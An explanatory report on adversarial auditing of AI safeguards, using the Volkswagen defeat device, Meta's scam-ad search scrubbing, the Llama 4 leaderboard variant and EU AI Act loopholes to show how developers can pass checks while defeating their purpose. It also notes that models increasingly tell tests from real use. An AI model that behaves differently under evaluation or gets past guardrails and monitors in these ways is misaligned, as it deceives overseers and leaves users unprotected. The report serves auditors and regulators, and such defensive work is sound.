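# Checking AI safeguards when the developer is the adversary

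## How a safeguard can be satisfied and defeated at once

An AI safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Companies that sell AI systems describe their safeguards in public documents and contracts, and a few jurisdictions legally require them to do so. People who check those descriptions usually assume that the company wants the safeguard to work but may have made a mistake. Adversarial checking assumes that the company may want the safeguard to fail and still pass inspection. This is possible because an inspector always measures something narrower than the safeguard's purpose, so a company that knows what the inspector will measure can meet that test with a safeguard that doesn't work.

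### Parties and terms

The developer builds or deploys an AI system and makes claims about its safety. In adversarial checking, the developer is also the suspect. The user relies on the system and normally sees only its replies. An auditor examines the system on somebody else's behalf, and a regulator writes or enforces the rules and can punish. These parties differ mainly in access. The developer holds the model, the code and the logs, and can quickly change any of them. The user has much less, even when the system is an AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with software tools. When somebody else runs the agent on a remote server, the user has only the developer's word that any declared safeguard is running, as Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

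A guardrail is a separate program or model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. For example, a small model might read each reply from a pharmacy chatbot and withhold any that gives a dangerous dose. A wrapper is software around a model that changes what goes in or what comes out. A bank that rents a general-purpose model might use one to silently add "discuss only our own accounts" to every customer's message. A fine-tune is a further round of training that changes how an existing model behaves. The same bank might train the rented model on thousands of old support conversations until it answers in the bank's manner. All three are common in honest products, but they matter for checking because a developer can add, remove or alter any of them without changing the product's name. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs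 as any customer can, may never notice the change.

When the developer is the adversary, the party that holds the records is the party under suspicion, so a log settles very little until somebody independent has confirmed it. Two related problems are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, a user attacks a well-meant system, for example by disguising a request for malware as homework. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats such malicious use as a separate category of risk. The developer is then the defender, and an investigator can usually take its logs at face value. In the second, a model misleads its examiners without anyone having built it to do so. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In that case the developer can lead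 the investigation, using all its internal records.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) also distinguishes between human and machine sources of deception, and concludes that the impulse to deceive has so far come mostly from humans. Its examples include smartphones with software that raises performance during common benchmarks. In practice, the two sources can be hard to tell apart. A developer whose system behaves better under test than in use can say that the model learned to do this in training, and an auditor with black-box access will have trouble showing otherwise.

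### What a check measures and what it is for

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes a check's stated criterion, which is what it measures, from its intended criterion, which is what the people who set the check wanted to establish. A hostile developer exploits the gap between the two. Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot to refuse 500 listed requests for help with poisons, because it wants to keep the chatbot from helping poisoners. A chatbot that refused those 500 and answered everything else would satisfy the stated criterion and defeat the intended one.

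Some gap between a safeguard's stated criterion and its purpose is unavoidable, even for honest developers, because any test samples only a few of very many cases. The gap becomes dangerous when the developer knows the criterion in advance and gains something by meeting only that criterion. This problem is older than the current AI industry. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) mentions a 1990s dispute between Pendragon and Sun Microsystems over a software benchmark called CaffeineMark, and then the now-standard example of diesel cars.

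### The Volkswagen case

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and aggravate asthma. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It applies with results from a dynamometer, a test bench on which the car's wheels turn rollers while the car stands still and the operator follows a published schedule of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel for the American market under a much stricter NOx limit. Its supervisors realised that they could not build one that would both meet the limit and attract enough buyers. The statement of facts that Volkswagen later agreed to with the US Department of Justice, as part of a guilty plea, describes what they did in unusual detail.

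Engineers wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles. When the car's behaviour matched a cycle, the engine ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a mode with much weaker emission controls, and NOx sometimes reached 35 times the limit. The EPA's later notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the software's inputs as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time, and barometric pressure.

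The software did not always recognise tests correctly. Around 2012 hardware began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the open road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could bear for long. To improve the detection, they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only on recognising a test. They also activated a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. A supervisor authorised this in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the function in new cars and then, during maintenance, in cars that customers already owned, and employees told regulators that the update was an improvement. Certification before sale could not have caught the change to customers' cars, which had already been on the road for years.

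The evidence came from outside the certification system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, knew of reports that some European diesels passed their tests and then polluted heavily in use. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads, for about $69,387 according to team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the team fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it over highway, city and mountain routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The same two cars passed on the dynamometer at California's own laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043.

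The high emissions were hard to explain innocently. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on every kind of route except steep rural roads. The Congressional Research Service, in *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016), took the BMW's result as a sign that compliance was technically feasible. Thompson and colleagues named no manufacturer and confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. The university confirmed only later, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), that both high emitters were Volkswagens.

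The team had measured a gap between emissions on the test bench and on the road, but did not have the software that would explain it. The explanation took another sixteen months. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues, and offered fixes that did not reveal the software's purpose. Regulators then threatened to refuse the certificates Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed supervisors and told California officials that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. Outside measurements had exposed the gap, but regulators learned its cause only because they threatened sales and an employee disobeyed instructions.

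The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to the joint announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (California Air Resources Board), the software turned full emission controls on only during official tests, and in normal driving the cars emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard. The notice covered roughly 482,000 cars. The total rose to about 590,000 after regulators added cars with larger 3-litre engines (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. One conviction, according to the US Department of Justice, was for destroying documents.

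### The defeat device as a definition

American law already had a term for such software, "defeat device". A manufacturer must disclose and justify every design element that senses a condition such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. The element is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving and none of a few listed exceptions applies, such as protecting the vehicle from damage. Ferrara applies the term to AI and makes recognising a test central to its meaning, though this is not part of the legal definition.

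Take a model M, the inputs it meets in evaluation, the inputs it meets in deployment, and a stated criterion φ, scored so that a higher value favours the developer. M has a defeat device if some measurable property π of the input meets three conditions:

1. **Discriminator.** The property tells the two settings apart, because it occurs at different rates in them: P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
2. **Concealed swap.** The model's output differs systematically with the property, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and the developer has not declared that π switches the behaviour.
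3. **Gap.** The expected score is higher under test than in use by some positive margin: E_eval(φ) − E_deploy(φ) ≥ Δ > 0.

Volkswagen's software fits this pattern. The discriminator was whether the car's driving matched the published drive cycle, and the software later also checked whether the steering wheel stayed still. The swap was a change of engine mode, which the company left out of its applications for certificates. To measure the gap, we can score each run 1 if the car stays within the NOx limit and 0 if it does not. The worst car in the West Virginia study then averages close to 1 on the test bench and 0 on the road.

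Some chatbots have a filter that refuses requests for malware and tells the user so. Such a chatbot also has a discriminator, because it sorts requests by content, and its behaviour changes with the result. But the developer has announced the filter, so the swap is not concealed, and the chatbot refuses in service just as it does under test, so there is no gap. Ferrara places such a filter outside the definition. This exclusion is useful because a definition that covered every system with context-dependent behaviour would cover nearly every product with a guardrail.

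Read literally, Ferrara's definition covers some models it is meant to exclude. Ferrara intends to leave out a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar material, on the ground that no input property drives the change. But an auditor might test a chatbot in English that the public uses in Welsh, and it might do worse in Welsh because its developer had little Welsh text to train on. Language is a measurable property that differs between the two settings, the output varies with it, the score drops, and perhaps nobody declared any of this. All three conditions then hold, so an auditor who establishes them has strong grounds for questions but not yet proof of cheating. Ferrara deliberately leaves out intention so that the definition covers both devices that a developer installs and devices that emerge from training. In the Volkswagen case, proof of intention came from emails, meetings and confessions,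 which a behavioural test cannot supply.

### Three forms of evasion

A defeat device is one way to satisfy a check and defeat its purpose. Two other ways don't meet the definition of a defeat device, and an auditor who looks only for differences between how a system behaves in testing and in use will miss them.

**The system behaves differently when tested.** The definition describes this form, and Ferrara also includes the special variant of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the LMArena leaderboard. No test under recognisable conditions can catch this behaviour, however long or strict the test is. The West Virginia team therefore measured cars in ordinary use, where nothing triggered the software to switch. An AI auditor's job is harder, because a tester controls a car on the road, whereas an AI service stays on the developer's computers and the developer can inspect every query as it arrives.

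**The safeguard always runs but has no effect.** Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that delivers financial news. Its developer finds a way to get false advice past the guardrail, and can then mislead users while showing genuine cryptographic proof that the guardrail processed each reply. The developer needs no discriminator, and the system may behave identically in test and in use, in which case the gap in the third condition is zero. Checks for presence, such as reading the code, inspecting the logs or verifying a proof of execution, do not detect this form, because the stated criterion ("the guardrail ran") is true every time. Comparing test with use does not detect it either. An auditor has to count the harmful replies that get through, which requires an independent way of knowing which replies are harmful.

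**The activity is arranged so that the rule does not apply.** Suppose a law requires a guardrail on any chatbot that gives the public medical advice. A developer renames its product a wellness game, leaves the answers unchanged, and runs no guardrail. The developer has not lied about a safeguard, because on its reading of the law it doesn't need one. Lawyers use the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The evaluation inputs in the definition do not exist, because nobody has ordered an evaluation. No technical check can catch this arrangement, however good the test questions or strong the cryptography. Someone has to compare what the product does for its users with the legislature's reason for the rule, and have the authority to act on the answer.

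## What a hostile developer controls, and the cases on record

Before testing anything, a checker needs a threat model, which is a written statement of what the adversary can change, what it knows about the coming check, and what it would gain by cheating. For an AI safeguard, the list of what the developer can change is long, because the developer runs nearly the whole system. The public record gives some indication of what developers do with that control, though it rarely establishes why.

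### An advice agent whose developer profits from bad advice

A hypothetical company runs a phone app in which an AI agent gives savers financial advice. The company advertises that a guardrail checks every answer for misleading advice before the customer sees it. The company also earns a commission whenever a customer buys one of a few high-fee funds. A working guardrail would block many of the answers that sell those funds, which would reduce the company's commission income. This example builds on the financial news agent that Jin and colleagues describe, and adds a financial motive for the developer.

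The company rents a general-purpose model from a supplier and has fine-tuned it on the company's own sales conversations. The model drafts each answer, and the guardrail, an open-source program, checks the draft and either blocks it or lets it through. A wrapper then formats the approved text for the phone screen, and a log records each step. The company configures all of this and keeps the log.

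### The control points

The table lists what the company controls, how each item could undermine the guardrail, and what trace might remain.

| What the developer controls | What could go wrong | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of its claims | "Every answer" turns out to exclude the alerts that the agent sends unprompted. | The advertisement, the contract and the terms of service differ, or the wording changes over time. |
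| Inputs the guardrail sees | The guardrail reads the answer without the customer's question, so it cannot tell that the advice is unsuitable. | The text that the guardrail received is shorter than the full conversation. |
| Model behind the guardrail | Customers get a different model from the one that auditors examined (model substitution). | Style, speed or typical errors shift, and the supplier's invoices name another model. |
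| Later fine-tunes | Training after the audit makes the agent favour the high-fee funds. | Bills for training appear after the audit date, and answers to repeated questions drift. |
| Wrapper after the guardrail | The wrapper drops a risk warning from text that the guardrail has approved. | Customers' screenshots do not match the approved text. |
| Settings | The threshold for blocking is so high that the guardrail blocks almost nothing. | The share of blocked answers drops suddenly on one date. |
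| Logs | Entries are missing, or somebody wrote them afterwards. | The log holds fewer conversations than customers' phones or payment records imply. |
| Version names | The company changes the system and keeps the old name. | Behaviour changes while the version number stays the same. |
| Access and data for auditors | Auditors get only conversations from quiet weeks or cautious customers. | Totals in the sample do not fit the company's published figures. |

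None of these traces proves cheating. The share of blocked answers might drop because somebody loosened the threshold, or because a better model now drafts fewer bad answers. The traces also differ in how easily the company could erase them. It can edit its own log, but not a customer's screenshot, the supplier's invoices or the fund companies' records of commissions paid. A checker should therefore find out early who else holds evidence, and collect it before the company knows what the checker will ask.

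The wording of a company's claim determines what anyone can later hold the company to. In September 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over scam advertisements. According to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content. That argument is reasonable for any large platform, and it shows why a checker should write down exactly what the developer has promised before testing. If the advice company has promised only to "work to reduce" misleading answers, almost no test result could contradict that promise.

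Access to data can be inadequate even when no one has falsified a record. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of their duty to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta is in noncompliance*, the concern in Meta's case was that burdensome procedures might leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. Such data weakens a study whether the cause is obstruction or bureaucracy, and the researcher can't easily tell which it is.

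The threat model should also record what the developer will know about the check. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms before an audit. A company with notice can change its system for the audit and change it back afterwards. For the advice agent, the checker would write down who knows the audit dates, which customer accounts the auditors will use, and whether anyone at the company has seen the questions.

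### Grades of adversary

Developers differ in how much effort they will put into defeating a check. A negligent developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone but doesn't make sure that the safeguard works. At the advice company, an update might silently disable the guardrail, and a month might pass before anyone looks. Jin and colleagues put negligent and malicious developers in one threat model, since either may send out answers that the declared guardrail never checked. But the two require very different investigations. A negligent company's logs are incomplete but truthful, its engineers answer questions, and an inspection announced in advance will often find the fault.

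An opportunistic developer exploits gaps in the check but builds nothing in order to deceive. It might test the guardrail four times and publish the best result, or hold back a risky update until the week after the audit. It doesn't forge records, so they are still worth reading. This behaviour is attractive mainly because it takes little effort, so unannounced tests and tighter rules remove much of it.

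A determined developer spends money and effort on deception and adapts as the checks improve, as Volkswagen did when it refined its test detection and gave regulators false explanations. The checker should expect altered logs and well-prepared answers, and should assume that the developer has read every published detection method. Evidence is useful only if the developer could not have produced it alone. Such checking is expensive and needs legal powers that a private auditor or a customer rarely has.

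What a checker needs also depends on how many people are involved. Suppose one engineer at the advice company, whose bonus depends on fund sales, quietly raises the blocking threshold. The change history still shows it, the managers want to find it, and a rule that two people must approve each change would make such a change much harder. The company is then the checker's ally, and the checker mostly needs good records. If the managers themselves want the threshold raised, the same people approve the change, keep the log and brief the auditors, so internal controls no longer protect anyone. The checker then mostly needs witnesses and documents, which are likelier to exist because a scheme of that size requires emails, meetings and instructions to staff who may object.

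### Meta and the searches that regulators would run

The fullest recent account of a company managing what regulators saw is about advertisements, but the control problem is the same. In 2024 Facebook and Instagram were showing Japanese users many scam ads, including celebrity endorsements that scammers had faked with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters described the company's response in a December 2025 investigation, which Carrier Management republished. The investigation drew on internal documents written over four years by staff in Meta's finance, legal, policy and safety departments.

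Anyone can search Meta's ads by keyword in its public database, the Ad Library. Meta staff noticed that Japanese regulators were using it as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted whatever looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose verification.

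Meta then added the tactic to what staff called a "general global playbook", for use in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. It compiled keyword lists for each country to imitate the searches regulators might run. Managers also proposed removing keyword search from the library, but the company decided against it because it feared how regulators would react.

The documents show that Meta's motive was financial. Staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue, which was $164.5 billion in 2024. They accepted that verification reduces scams, and in Meta's own tests, scams fell by up to 29% in places that required it. Meta could have introduced verification in any country in less than six weeks. Instead, it chose a "reactive only" position, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers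 mandated it.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads is not misleading, because the ads disappear from the platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. He denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation, described verification as one measure among many, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Blaze Media's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation* (2026) carries a fuller reply, in which the company disputed Reuters's reading of the documents and complained that Reuters would not share details of them.

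Stone is right that deleting scam ads is good, but finding fewer of them in the library is weak evidence about the platform as a whole. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 brings the regulators' count to zero and leaves 95% of the scams in place. The searches were a fair sample of the platform only while Meta treated the ads they found like all the others. The fall in user reports would be better evidence, since users don't search from a list that Meta has guessed, but Meta supplies that figure, and people don't report every scam they see.

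The case also fits Ferrara's definition of a defeat device well if we treat Meta's ad enforcement as the system under test. Ads that regulators look up are more likely than ads in general to match a keyword on the list. Without telling the regulators, Meta enforced its rules more strictly against matching ads, which made its enforcement look better under test than in use. Every deletion was genuine, so a checker who looked only for fake results would have found none.

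This is the strongest of the recent cases on intent, because staff wrote down whom they wanted to keep from finding the ads. Their words are evidence that they meant to shape what regulators saw, but much weaker evidence that anyone wanted the scams themselves, since the same campaign included a real effort to reduce them. The regulators' searches also seem to have been an informal test, so it isn't clear that Meta broke any rule by preparing for it. Outsiders still depend on Reuters's reading of the documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* records an award for the wider series on Meta, which adds to the reporting's considerable standing but doesn't settle disputes about what a memo meant.

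Authorities have since accused Meta over the scams themselves. Rhode Island sued in October 2026, alleging that the company profited from scam ads and helped create them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk properly. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, quotes its finding that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta rejected the findings and said that it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year, as ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports. Both cases are unresolved, and the Commission's reported findings do not mention the cleaned-up searches.

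### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that Meta's announcement attached that rating to an "experimental chat" version. This version ranked second on the leaderboard and was not the model Meta had released.

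LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and testing the public model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version had given long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and that it fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The public version ranked 32nd on 12 April. The scores of neighbouring models often differ very little, so the drop in rank makes the difference sound larger than it was, but a buyer who chose Maverick for its second place would have got a different model from the one that earned it.

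LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned this model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta answered that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

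Meta plainly chose to submit a special model, but it is harder to establish whether it meant to mislead, because the word "experimental" appeared both in the announcement and in the model's name on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, but faults Meta for not mentioning that the results did not apply to the downloadable version. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that many users assumed the results did apply to that version. Ferrara's decision to class the case as a defeat device is therefore open to doubt, because the concealment was only partial. Meta disclosed that the tested model was experimental, but not that it was unavailable to download.

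The leaderboard's practices made this easier. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of its comparisons and found an unstated policy that let selected companies test many models privately and publish only the results they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before the Llama 4 release. They also found no guarantee that a model on the public leaderboard matched the one available to customers.

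Private testing of this kind inflates scores even if nobody tunes a model for the test. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. A company that publishes only that score misleads its readers, even though the measurement is real. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their interest is a reason to check the counts, but the calculation above doesn't depend on it.

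Some accounts are harsher. The AI newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the leaderboard results "fake" because Meta had not released the model behind them. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is an admission from a very senior employee, but LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. The evidence fits an opportunistic developer and a vague rule. LMArena apparently agreed, since it promised to update its policies. The leaderboard measured popularity rather than safety, but a company could treat a safety leaderboard with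 similarly loose rules the same way.

### Disputes in Facebook's research partnerships

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two older disputes over Facebook's work with outside scientists as signs that platforms can behave differently under audit and in ordinary operation. The first involved Social Science One, a project through which the company shared data with academics. It suffered a major setback when consistency problems came to light in the data. In the second, independent scientists worked with Meta to study whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm polarises users. Critics later pointed to discrepancies between the algorithm's behaviour before and during the study.

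Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention these episodes briefly and include no explanation from Meta or evidence of purpose, so their account can't show intent in either. Negligence could explain the first, since a faulty export can easily produce inconsistent data. The second could have been an attempt to look better under study, but a company might also change its algorithm in those months for unrelated reasons. Much depends on whether Meta had agreed to keep the algorithm unchanged or to disclose changes. If the agreement required neither, the fault lay partly in the agreement.

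The damage to the research doesn't depend on the motive. Scientists who measure an algorithm during an unusual period may mistake the result for the platform's normal effect. Two modest precautions would help whether or not the partner is honest. Researchers can require a dated history of changes to the system, covering some months on either side of the study, and compare totals in the data with figures from a source the company doesn't control.

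### The case for not presuming malice

Only one of these cases has documentary evidence that staff set out to influence what a regulator saw, and Meta disputes Reuters's reading of it. A checker should therefore be cautious about treating a suspicious result as proof of a hostile developer. Safeguards built by honest developers also fail often. When Jin and colleagues ran a widely used guardrail model on a public set of test conversations, without anyone trying to defeat it, it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. An auditor who found a similar miss rate at the advice company could not infer sabotage from that number alone.

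When few developers cheat, even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest developers than cheats. If 5 developers in 100 cheat, a test that flags 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest developers will flag 4.5 cheats and 9.5 honest developers on average, so about two thirds of those flagged would be honest. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true share of developers who cheat. But unless cheating is common or the test hardly ever flags an honest developer, a flag should be treated as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

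Suspicion also discourages developers from sharing information. Meta built the Ad Library voluntarily, and its keyword search made scam ads easier to find than in Google's equivalent. Regulators reasonably used that openness against the company, and managers then considered removing the feature. A firm that expects every disclosure to be used against it has good reason to disclose less. Honest developers are also the best source on why safeguards fail, since they hold the logs and want to know the answer.

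These are strong objections to assuming guilt when interpreting a result, but much weaker objections to assuming hostility when designing the check. A checker can run an unannounced test or keep an independent copy of the log without accusing anyone, and both will catch a negligent developer as well as a determined one. The main objection to hostile-proof design is that it is expensive, and a checker can limit the expense by looking at incentives first. A developer who loses customers whenever its guardrail fails may need only an ordinary inspection. The advice company earns a commission on many of the answers that its guardrail misses, so its checker should plan for at least an opportunistic adversary from the start.

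## Writing rules that cannot be met in letter only

Avoision means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. An auditor has no violation to find, so the people who write the rule have to prevent avoision by reading their own draft as a hostile developer's lawyer would.

### Avoision under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies according to the risk their AI poses. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on the most capable general-purpose models. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, searched the Act for openings for avoision. They count a manoeuvre as avoision only if it meets three tests:

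1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs against the law's intent in some way.
3. It makes economic sense, for example because it costs less than compliance.

The economic test is easy to meet. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Intent is harder to establish, because the Act's stated aims are both to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to encourage innovation, so a company can defend many workarounds as innovation.

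Yew and colleagues sort the manoeuvres into three tiers, by how much of the law the company escapes. The most far-reaching manoeuvres put a product outside the Act's scope altogether. The Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants, and adds a recruiter who clicks "approve" on each score. The company could argue that its software merely advises a human, has no autonomy, and so isn't an AI system in the Act's sense. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer. The recruiter may do little to protect applicants, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice and pass on its mistakes.

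Other manoeuvres use the Act's exemptions. The Act exempts systems that a company develops solely for scientific research, and it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could therefore label product development as research, publish nothing, and later use the results in its products. Yew and colleagues cite the precedent of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules.

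In the last tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. Software built for schools can count as high-risk. If the company instead presents the software as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, it faces fewer requirements and may reach just as many pupils.

Most of these cases are predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision under the Act, which was still new, and they rely heavily on examples from other areas of law. Some of those examples closely resemble the predicted cases. Google argued in court that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to processing on its remote servers, though the court refused to dismiss the case. Microsoft avoided giving students information about their data by arguing that their school was responsible for it under EU privacy law.

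Documented cases of evasion under the AI Act itself are still hard to find, partly because few companies will bother to evade duties they don't yet have. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education to December 2027, and those for safety components in products to August 2028.

### Repairs to the Act so far

Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers confirm the Act still covers systems with human or software veneers. They want technical standards to specify what a company must release to earn the open-source exemption, which benchmarks it should use, and how it should count computation when it trains a model in many places at once. They also suggest that independent third parties assess risk, because companies now mostly classify their own systems.

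The European Commission has since moved in this direction on several points. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under the draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If a company splits its product into several systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, authorities will assess them as one system.

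The recruiter who clicks "approve" may still help the company claim an exemption. The Act exempts systems that do only limited work, such as preparing material for a human's assessment, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the degree of human involvement may support such a claim. The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly, according to Cuatrecasas, also a law firm. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission would accept a system that refers a human to relevant data, but not one that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation. A score for each applicant is clearly an evaluation. But the company might replace the score with a few "relevant facts" selected by the same model, and recruiters might go on making the same decisions. The product's documentation would not show whether this had happened, so someone would have to compare recruiters' decisions with and without the tool.

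The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also covers relabelled products. It says a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. If the provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. That should cover many school products sold as general-purpose systems. However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that writes "not for use in schools" in all of them, knowing that schools are its main customers, has a much stronger argument that its system isn't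 high-risk. The draft also isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already narrow the open-source exemption for general-purpose models. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. These conditions exclude some models that are open in name only, but not a model so expensive to run that hardly anybody outside the company can use it, which is another possibility Yew and colleagues raise.

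### Adding up the computation

Several laws use how much computation went into training a model to decide whether it needs closer attention. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetical step. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and a company can estimate the amount before training begins. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

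Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and later trains it further with 6×10^24 more. Each run is below the limit of 10^25, so a regulator who counts them separately will ask for nothing extra. Together they total 1.4×10^25, which is 40% over the limit.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, described this problem in a now-revoked US executive order, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. They proposed counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% at 14.4%. The later run in the example above is 75% of the original, which is above this threshold.

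Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the treatment of later training depends on who does it. If the original provider or someone acting on its behalf does the training, the Commission counts the result as the same model and adds the runs together. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the provider's own later training never creates a new model, so a developer can't restart the count by renaming the model.

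An unrelated company that does the later training normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model trained with 8×10^24 operations, that is about 2.7×10^24. It must then also count the computation used to produce any existing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that it builds on. The table applies these rules to the same starting model.

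| Who trains the model further | Operations added | Total | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 6×10^24 | 1.4×10^25 | The provider must notify the Commission. |
| An unrelated company | 6×10^24 | 1.4×10^25 | The company becomes a provider, counts both runs, and must notify. |
| An unrelated company | 2.5×10^24 | 1.05×10^25 | The company normally doesn't become a provider, and the original provider has used only 8×10^24. |

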